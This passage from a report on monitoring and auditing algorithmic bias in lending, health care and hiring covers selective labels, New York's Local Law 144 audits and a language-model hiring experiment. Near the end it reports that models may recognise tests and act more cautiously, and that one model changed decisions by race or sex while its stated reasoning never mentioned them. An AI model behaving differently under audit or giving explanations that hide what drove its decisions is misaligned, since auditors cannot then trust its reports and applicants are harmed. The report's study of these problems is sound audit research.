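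If the employer can assume a limit on how fast the gap grows, it can make a limited forecast and use it to decide when to check again. For example, if today's gap is at most 2 points and can grow by no more than 1 point a month, it will be at most 5 points in three months. But the monthly limit has to come from knowledge of the applicants, the colleges and the job market, because a gap that has moved slowly for ten years can still jump when the colleges rename their certificates.

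## Detecting bias when outcomes or group membership are unknown

Comparing error rates between groups requires knowing each person's group and the outcome of each case. Outcomes may be unknown for years or known only for some people, and many organisations never record group membership. Statistical methods can compensate for some of the missing data, but they rely on assumptions that can't be checked without that data.

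### Outcomes known only for the people selected

A lender must give an applicant a loan to learn whether she repays it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is a recorded outcome. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of it in hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and medical testing, where hospitals find a disease only in patients doctors choose to test.

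Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 300 |
| Approved and repaid | 450 | 270 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 500 | 700 |

The lender can calculate its selection rates, 50% and 30%, and its predictive value, which is 90% for both sexes. It cannot calculate the true positive rate, because it does not know how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. Even a regulator who cares only about selection rates needs the missing outcomes to work out how much equalizing those rates would reduce accuracy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what can be learned about that trade-off from the recorded outcomes.

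Leaving out the rejected applicants does not help. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap in true positive rates among approved applicants is always zero. The lender approved all of them, so the rate is 100% for both sexes, no matter whom it rejected.

The data limit the gap only very loosely. If none of the rejected men would have repaid, the true positive rate for men is 100%. If all of them would have, it is 450 of 950, or 47%. For women the range is 28% to 100%. The gap could be anything from 72 points in favour of men to 53 points in favour of women. Assuming that rejected applicants would repay no more often than approved ones barely narrows this range, to between 70 points in favour of men and 50 points in favour of women.

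A small experiment narrows the range much more. Suppose the lender also gives loans to 100 rejected men and 100 rejected women, all chosen at random, and half of each group repays. The margin of error is about 10 points, so between 40% and 60% of all the rejected applicants in each group would probably repay. The true positive rate is then 60% to 69% for men and 39% to 49% for women, so the gap is between 11 and 30 points in favour of men. About 100 of the 200 experimental loans would default.

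Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes instead, a practice that *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls "reject inference". One way is to train a model on approved applicants and use it to predict whether each rejected applicant would have repaid. If the predictions are less accurate for one group, they can hide a bias. Suppose half of the rejected applicants of each sex would have repaid. The true positive rates are then 64% for men and 44% for women. If the model is right about the men but predicts that only 20% of the rejected women would have repaid, the estimated rate for women rises to 66%, and the gap seems to disappear.

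Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this distortion depends on the prediction error multiplied by the group's rejection rate, so a lender has to predict most accurately for the group it rejects most. They also give conditions that guarantee a small true gap. For example, if the measure is the share of correct decisions, the true gap is at most 4 points when the estimated gap and the distortion are each at most 2 points.

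The distortion depends on unknown outcomes, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from applicants the lender approved in the past, giving more weight to those who resemble rejected applicants. This cannot work for kinds of applicants the lender has never approved, so their algorithm also encourages some exploratory approvals. In partly simulated tests, the algorithm was about as fair as a program that had all the true outcomes.

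Even for approved applicants, outcomes take time to learn. On a three-year loan, a borrower may default within months, but full repayment usually takes three years. A lender that counts only finished loans will see mostly defaults at first, and a group that has only recently started borrowing will look riskier than it is. Comparing loans of the same age, such as by the share in default after 12 months, avoids this error. However, it misses later defaults, and a gap between groups that opens today will not show up for a year.

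### Estimating gaps without any new outcomes

A hospital that has just bought a model may have no outcome data of its own. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* shows how the hospital can still estimate base rates and some fairness gaps, provided that only the base rates differ from those where the developers tested the model. Each group's true and false positive rates are then the same in both places, so the only unknown is each group's base rate.

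1. From old records with known outcomes, measure each group's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR).
2. At the new hospital, count the share of each group that the model flags.
3. Calculate the base rate that would produce this share: *p* = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).
4. Use *p* to calculate each group's predictive value or accuracy, and compare the groups.

Suppose the TPR is 80% and the FPR 10% for both younger and older patients, and the model flags 24% of the younger patients and 38% of the older ones. The base rates must then be 20% and 40%, and the predictive values 67% and 84%, so a flag is less reliable for a younger patient. The hospital can find the gap in selection rates without this method, by counting flags. It cannot use the method to check equalized odds, because the calculation assumes that the error rates have not changed.

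The estimated base rate is less precise than the share of patients flagged. With 500 older patients, the margin of error on that share is about 4 points. Dividing by TPR − FPR, or 0.7, gives a margin of about 6 points on the base rate. If a weaker model's TPR and FPR were only 20 points apart, the margin would be about 21 points. Errors in the old TPR and FPR add to the uncertainty.

Another method uses every patient's score instead of the share above a cut-off. It averages the scores to get a new base rate, corrects the scores to fit that rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Asiaee and Aryan recommend this method when the original scores are well calibrated, and the counting method when the model may be wrong. The two methods did about equally well in their tests.

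They also used the estimated base rates to choose a separate threshold for each sex on income records. When the share of people with high incomes was 15% in one group and 40% in the other, the new thresholds cut the gap in selection rates from 18.9 points to 1.3, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. When the base rates were closer, at 20% and 25%, the gap fell from 14.9 points to 0.4, and accuracy fell by half a point. Only the base rates shifted in these records, so the results show how well the method works when its assumption is true.

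When the assumption is false, the same calculation can get the direction of a gap wrong. Suppose older patients' true base rate is 30%, and the new hospital's scanner makes healthy older patients look ill more often, doubling their FPR to 20%. The model still flags 38% of older patients (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), so the hospital still estimates a base rate of 40% and a predictive value of 84%. Their true predictive value is 63%, which is lower than the younger patients' 67%.

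The method can also miss a change completely. In the earlier example, the program did not recognise the new course's certificate and kept selecting 31% of applicants. From that share, an employer would estimate that the base rate was still 30%, when it had risen to 50%. The employer would also keep assuming a TPR of 80%, when it had dropped to 52%.

Repeating the calculation at several cut-offs is a partial check. Under a pure base-rate shift, every cut-off should give the same base rate, apart from sampling error. This check would probably detect the effect of the scanner but would miss that of the new course, because the course left every score unchanged. Leest and colleagues explain that a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is hard to detect because it involves a variable that the monitor cannot observe. To rule out such a change, the hospital would have to find out what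 happened to at least a random sample of its patients.

### When nobody has recorded the group

American law generally bars lenders from asking about race on applications for credit cards or car loans. Analysts testing these lenders for bias often estimate race from names and addresses. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census figures on the race of people with the applicant's surname, then adjusts them for where the applicant lives. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are 0.4 / 0.6 × 3, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

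If the analyst then labels each applicant with the more likely race, some labels will be wrong. Random errors make a gap look smaller because they mix the groups. If 80% of the people labelled Black are Black and 90% of those labelled white are white, the measured gap is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1, or 70%, of the true one, so a gap of 10 points looks like 7.

Mistakes in inferring race are often not random, because an applicant's address can affect both the inferred race and the lender's decision. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants, 60% of Black applicants from mixed neighbourhoods and 40% of Black applicants from mostly Black ones. If half of the Black applicants come from each kind of neighbourhood, the true gap in approval rates is 10 percentage points. An analyst who identifies only the Black applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods, and counts the rest as white, will measure a gap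 of 20 points.

Inferred labels also become less accurate as people move. If a neighbourhood's racial makeup changes after the last census, the measured gap between groups may change even though the lender treats everyone as before. Asking a random sample of applicants for their race would show how often the labels are wrong and for whom. Names and addresses are almost useless for inferring some attributes, including most disabilities.

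Asking people directly gives better data but creates a privacy problem. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, which tests for bias often require. Van Bekkum (2024) examines this conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market.

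The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader permission in a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems. An employer can therefore rely on it to test hiring software it has bought. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026.

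The permission is for exceptional cases in which using the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Its main conditions are:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data, protects people's identities and controls who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
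- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The deletion rule fits a single test better than continuous monitoring. An employer that corrects a gap in March must delete the data it used, so it would need new data to check in September whether the gap had returned. It is unclear whether the mere possibility of a new gap would make collecting that data "strictly necessary". But Article 4a gives special weight to cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which may help organisations that use such systems. Inferring ethnicity from surnames would probably not avoid the rule, since the result is also information about ethnic origin.

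In January, the EU's data protection bodies had recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) went further in its briefing, objecting that the proposal made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. It called this especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. The final text partly supports this complaint, because the extended permission does not require anyone to look for bias. Organisations could hold more sensitive data without doing much more testing. But without any data on disability, nobody can measure whether a system treats disabled people worse.

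### Finding which subgroup has lost accuracy

An analyst with inputs and outcomes from both the old and the new setting can try to find out who is worse off and why. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% accurate at another. The average has hardly changed, but accuracy may have dropped sharply for some patients. Their framework, SHIFT, first tests for a large drop in accuracy in any sizeable subgroup, then looks for the variables that could explain it.

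SHIFT divides each subgroup's loss of accuracy into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of simple cases and 30% of complex ones, and 20% of a subgroup's cases are complex. The subgroup's error rate is 14%. At a new hospital, half of the subgroup's cases are complex, which alone would raise the rate to 20%. If the error rate on simple cases also rises to 16%, the total becomes 23%. Covariate shift accounts for 6 of the 9 extra points, and the changed relation for the other 3.

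The procedure has four steps:

1. The analyst chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop worth investigating, such as 5% of people and 5 points of accuracy.
2. Using part of the data, SHIFT searches for the subgroup with the worst drop from each kind of change.
3. It tests on the rest of the data whether the drop exceeds the chosen limit. Testing on the same data could mistake a chance pattern for a real drop.
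4. If it does, SHIFT tests whether a change involving only one variable, or one set of variables, could explain the drop.

In the last step, SHIFT flags every explanation that the data do not rule out. A small dataset rules out few explanations, so a flag is a lead for an expert to investigate. The subgroups are defined by combinations of inputs and may not match any protected group, so someone still has to check who is in them. A lender that knows outcomes only for approved applicants can diagnose a loss of accuracy only among those applicants.

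Singh and colleagues tested SHIFT on simulated data with 8,000 records from each setting. When the relation between inputs and outcome changed for one subgroup, SHIFT detected the change in 56% of trials, compared with 26% and 6% for two established tests. When the inputs changed, it detected the change in 94% of trials, compared with 0% and 46%. In another simulation, other methods flagged a variable that had changed without affecting the model's errors, but SHIFT did not.

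The researchers then took a model trained on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance and applied it in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average, but by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. SHIFT identified demographic variables as a possible explanation. The researchers compared three ways to update the model, one using only the employment-related variables that another method had identified. They measured the results by AUC, a score of how well a model ranks people, where 50 is no better than chance.

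| Model | AUC for everyone | AUC for the subgroup that full retraining harmed most |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | Not reported |
| Retrained for everyone on all variables | 73.0 | 41.8 |
| Retrained for everyone on employment-related variables | 73.0 | Not reported |
| Updated only for the subgroup and variables SHIFT found | 74.8 | 66.4 |

The targeted update did better on both measures, but the evidence for its advantage is not strong. The confidence intervals for the updated models overlap, and those for the harmed subgroup are very wide, at 24.6 to 59.2 after full retraining and 46.8 to 83.6 after the targeted update.

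In the other case study, a model that predicts hospital readmissions moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves patients with little money or insurance. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but when SHIFT tested for covariate shift, it found a subgroup, 41.8% of the new patients, in which accuracy fell by 15.4%. For both kinds of change, the number of emergency department visits best explained the drop. This suggested that the variable's meaning had changed, and the researchers found that the two hospitals' data had been extracted differently. Retraining the model alone would not have fixed the faulty visit counts. After the researchers corrected the extraction, SHIFT no longer found a significant drop from covariate shift in any subgroup.

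## What bias audits can and cannot show

A monitor checks only the decisions a system makes. An auditor can also invent cases, such as two CVs that differ only in the name, and question the choices behind the system. Obermeyer and colleagues' study of hospital software was in effect an audit, and it found a bias that a monitor of the software's cost forecasts would probably have missed. But an audit covers a system at one time, under conditions that the auditor chose or the owner allowed.

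### Five choices in an audit

American and European laws now demand audits, but *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that what it means to audit an AI often remains vague. An auditor of a hiring program has to make at least five choices:

1. The system. The auditor can examine a model alone, or the model together with its cut-off score and the recruiters who read its output.
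2. The data. Past decisions show what happened to real applicants. Altered applications show how the program responds to a single change, such as a different name.
3. The groups. Women and Black applicants may each do well on average while Black women do badly, so combinations matter too.
4. The measure. Selection rates require only the decisions. Error rates also require knowing who was qualified.
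5. The access. The auditor may get a spreadsheet of past results, permission to submit test cases, or the model itself and its training data.

New York City wrote some of these choices into law. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

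| Choice | What Local Law 144 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System | An audit of tools that replace or "substantially assist" human judgment | Whether a tool counts, which the employer decides |
| Data | Records of real use, or test data if there are too few records | Whose records, for which jobs and from what period |
| Groups | Sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations | Age, disability and other attributes |
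| Measure | Impact ratios | Any passing mark |
| Access | An independent auditor | How the auditor examines the tool |

The impact ratio is the ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. The city requires employers to publish a summary of the results and to tell applicants about the tool, but it doesn't ban tools with low ratios. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave it to auditors, or to bodies that set standards for them, to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

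Even the prescribed measure can miss a bias. If a tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, which gives an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for women at the interview cut-off is 5 / 15, or 0.33.

### What averages hide

The city lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, show how much this can conceal. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

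For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played the games from how random people in its database played them. An applicant who scored above 0.5 got a "recommend". Employers were unlikely to consider the others, about 42% of applications.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is therefore 0.525 / 0.583, or 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. In an earlier analysis, researchers from pymetrics also reported pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under American law.

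Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.62% showed adverse impact against them. For Asian applicants, it was 5.32% of 883 positions. Of the Black applicants, 30.70% applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group, and 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants went to such positions. The researchers' press summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the 25.87% as a share of applicants, but the paper gives it as a share of applications.

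Stanford HAI explains the difference with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the cancellation looks like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
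| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the total looks equal. In the real data, the average presumably more often mixed a few positions with large gaps and many with small ones. Exact opposites like these jobs were probably not the main reason, since only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

Pooling results across jobs can even reverse a gap when groups apply for different jobs. Suppose the warehouse program selects 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and the finance program selects 40% and 30%. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.75 for both jobs. If 90 of 100 Black applicants but only 30 of 100 white applicants apply for the warehouse job, and the rest apply for the finance job, the pooled selection rates are 57% for Black applicants and 52% for white applicants.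 If Black applicants later apply for the two jobs in the same proportions as white applicants, their pooled rate drops to 39%, although neither program has changed.

Examining each job separately makes adverse impact harder to detect, because single jobs have fewer applicants. Suppose a program recommends 20 of 40 applicants from one group and 14 of 40 from another. The ratio of their selection rates is 0.70, but the gap is only 1.36 times its standard error, and the test requires 1.96. With 100 applicants in each group and the same rates, the gap is 2.15 times its standard error and counts as adverse impact. An auditor who tests hundreds of jobs will also find some gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, which lowered the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

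The study has other limits. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race. The researchers saw recommendations, not hiring decisions, and had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

The result is still striking because pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training included a constraint on adverse impact. Later applicants may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics checked its models, but Bommasani and colleagues do not test this explanation.

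### The same applicants, rejected again and again

An audit of one employer cannot show whether other employers are rejecting the same people. The researchers could check this because the pymetrics records included the same applicants' results across employers. Of applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, compared with the roughly 3% expected if each position had independently rejected the average 42%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none.

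The researchers made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and found that repeated rejection was more common than chance would predict at every number of applications. It was no more common than chance would predict in data from an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies that did not share one screening vendor.

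Part of the reason is that 42 models served positions at more than one employer, so an applicant who failed at one would fail at the others. The company also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, which meant similar models would score the same results similarly.

In a test that would be impossible with human recruiters, the researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. They got usable results for 939 people, each of whom would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely within a realistic range of positions, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

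These figures show that the harm critics of algorithmic monoculture worry about can be measured, provided someone can link one person's applications across employers. They do not settle the dispute over monoculture, because they cannot show whether a shared vendor reduced the total number of people hired.

### Tests that are simpler than the job

Auditors often test language models with short, artificial tasks. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether the results carry over to a more realistic hiring task. They told models to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview candidates. The candidates' CVs were real ones from information technology, with the names changed to suggest a different race or sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

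In the simple version, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. For Mistral Small 24B, a model that anyone can download, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and asked for a plain yes or no.

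Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Bai and colleagues had found the opposite when they made GPT-4 divide two posts between a Black and a white candidate. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the bias, but the gaps stayed about the same after they removed it. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. An auditor who tested only one of these prompts could have found a racial gap or none in the same model, depending on the prompt.

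Removing names from the CVs would not have eliminated the bias. When the researchers added a college alumni network membership to anonymous CVs, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

The experiment is simpler than real hiring. Most of its prompts had no detailed job description, and it compared only two races and two sexes. Newer models may behave differently, but the main lesson for auditors probably does not depend on the model. The prompt is part of the system, so auditing a model with one prompt may reveal little about how it behaves with another.

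Agents raise a further difficulty because they make a chain of choices. A recruiting agent may write a search, open some of the profiles it finds, draw up a shortlist and contact the people on it. Suppose a group passes each of three stages at 90% of the rate of the most favoured group. Each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it, because the overall ratio is 0.9³, or 0.73. People the first search missed do not appear in later records, so an auditor also needs to know who was available to find.

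An auditor learns less from changing a name when testing an agent than when testing a program that makes a single decision. An early difference can lead the agent to open different pages and then judge different evidence. The auditor has to repeat the entire task many times and compare the results at each stage and at the end.

Language models can also sometimes recognise a test, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. A bare CV for an unnamed company looks artificial. If a model responds more cautiously in such cases, the audit will understate its bias. Karvonen and Marks did not examine whether this explains their results, and the extra details could have changed the decisions for other reasons. Auditors can reduce the risk by using real job advertisements, mixing test applications with genuine ones and comparing the test results with records from actual use.

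### What outsiders can establish

An outsider who is allowed to submit applications to a hiring program and see its decisions can test it for bias without examining the model inside. If changing only the name on a CV repeatedly changes the outcome, the name affects the decision. The test cannot show how often such cases arise among real applicants or how many qualified people the program rejects.

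The model's own explanations are little help in detecting bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either one in those cases.

Access to the model's internals makes other tests and repairs possible. Karvonen and Marks used the activations, the numbers that a model calculates as it processes text, in four steps:

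1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, and average its activations for each group.
2. Use the difference between the averages to find a direction, *u*, that represents the attribute, such as race.
3. Calculate *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along that direction.
4. While the model reads an application, replace each activation *v* with *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

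The last step moves every application to the same neutral point along the direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the group averages are 2 and 4, an application at 3.8 moves to 3. In the open models, this cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An auditor who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot do any of this.

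An employer that uses a hiring tool may have little more access to it than an outsider. Most employers lease their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that they and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data and the workings of its software. New York City can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere.

### How a firm can shape its own audit

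The firm that commissions an audit often decides what the auditor examines. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published under Local Law 144 between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Most of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data. One set of test data consisted of randomly generated scores, and another produced the same selection rate for every group. Such results don't show how a tool treats applicants.

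Audits based on real hiring records could also reveal little about an employer, because the pooling rule lets it publish an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these reports probably included results from the same analyses. Readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that published it.

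Missing information about applicants creates another gap. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If a program selected *s* of *n* known members of a group, and *x* other applicants might belong to it, the group's true selection rate lies between:

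*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose a program selects 45% of the 100 applicants known to be Black and 50% of white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. If another 60 applicants did not state their race and all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 28% to 66%, and the ratio from 0.56 to 1.31. By this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios in the audits that gave enough information could have been below 0.8. However, the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

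One vendor wrote that its bias audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Firms also decide whether an audit happens. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they say they use it.

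An employer that publishes a bad audit result could face a discrimination claim. The penalty for breaking the audit law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. *Null Compliance* notes that a discrimination case can cost far more, which gives employers a financial reason not to find out whether their systems are biased.

### New York's law in practice

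*Null Compliance* reports a study in which 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The missing reports did not prove that anyone had broken the law. An employer might have no automated tool, might have decided that its tool was outside the law, or might have posted the report where the students could not find it. The paper uses "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

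Among the audits that employers published, nearly all the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them. But in the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a single audit can report dozens of ratios.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who reviews the work of public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city department responsible for enforcement had checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.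 They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

Relying on complaints is a weak way to enforce this law, because a rejected applicant may not know that a program was involved. *Null Compliance* described the department as having no power to investigate without a complaint. But Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the comptroller concluded the department had that power but rarely used it. Their employer, DCI, sells audits under the law, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

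The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part, including better handling of complaints and checks on whether employers repeat their audits each year. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

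Enforcement may soon change. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that its commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. More inspections would probably lead more employers to publish audits, but would not make the prescribed measures better at detecting bias.

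### How long a result remains valid

Under Local Law 144, an audit remains current for a year, however much the tool or its users change in that time. If an auditor uses the previous 12 months of records, the evidence will be between one and two years old when the audit expires. Some evidence is even older. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023, but only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024, and some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones.

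Old records can hide a recent change from an auditor, as they can from a monitor. Suppose a program selects 50% of applicants from each of two groups for 11 months. In the twelfth month, colleges rename their certificates and the rate for one group falls to 30%. If the number of applicants from each group is the same every month, that group's rate for the whole year is 48.3%. The impact ratio in the year's audit is therefore 0.97, although the ratio for current applicants is 0.6.

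Readers of the published audits could rarely tell whether a tool had changed. Reports gave no version number or other way to identify a substantial update, so a different ratio in 2024 might have reflected a new model, new applicants or a new choice of data. Some firms overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers keep every report online, state the tool's version and the period the data cover, and send copies to a public archive.

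Changing a language model's prompt can make an audit result obsolete, as the hiring experiment showed. A sensible rule would be to repeat the audit on a fixed date and after any change to the model, the prompt or the cut-off. This need not be expensive, because an employer can keep a set of test applications and rerun it after every update, several times if the model's answers vary.

A fixed test set represents the applicants of the year it was assembled. Its CVs with the old certificate names would keep passing after the colleges had changed those names. The set therefore needs fresh applications, and a monitor has to cover the time between audits.

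### Why audits are still worth doing

People can learn more from a failed audit than from a passed one. If a careful test finds that changing a name changes the decision, the employer has a specific problem to investigate. A pass shows only that the auditor found no gap with the chosen data, groups and measure. Many of the faults in New York's audits make passes unreliable but are weaker reasons to doubt a clear failure on an employer's own recent data.

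Publishing audits also lets other people check them, which helped the comptroller find potential violations that the city had missed. *Null Compliance* notes that no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers, so applicants have no comparable information about them.

Outsiders can find important biases without full access to a vendor's software. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, but they had records from real use, a way to follow applicants between employers, and an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto their research. Those conditions seem to have mattered more than the statistical method, since the basic calculation was a ratio of two selection rates.

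Such access is rare, and it depended on the company's consent. The researchers worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, or even from asking applicants about their race. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the European Union has done for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

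## Who answers for bias that appears after deployment

An audit or monitoring can show that a screening program has started to reject qualified people from one group, but not who should have prevented it. The developer may truthfully say that the program was fair when it was released, and the employer may truthfully say that it bought a tested product and changed nothing.

### The responsibility gap

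Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for what certain machines do. On his account, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between actions in light of them.

Responsibility for harm from ordinary products is usually easy to assign, because the maker passes control to the user through the instructions. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that.

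Machines that learn in use upset this arrangement. Matthias describes an office elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. No operator gave the elevator a bad command. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the elevator had changed its own settings since installation. The delay is not necessarily a design fault either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

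His argument is about machines that rewrite their own rules, but a frozen program can create a similar problem when the world around it changes. Blame seems to require knowing both that the screening program relies on the names of certificates and that some colleges have renamed theirs. The developer knows only the first, and the employer may know only the second.

### Foreseeing change without foreseeing the details

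One argument is that an employer can be blamed for running a program without a monitor, even if it could not predict the particular change that made the program biased. Similarly, a driver who never has his brakes checked cannot excuse a crash by saying that he did not know which day they would fail. An employer that runs a program for years knows that its applicants will change somehow, so it is responsible for choosing not to monitor the program.

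Matthias partly anticipates this. He grants in a footnote that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he calls that a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. In hiring, the employer usually has a safer option, such as using the same program with a monitor or having recruiters read a random sample of the rejected applications.

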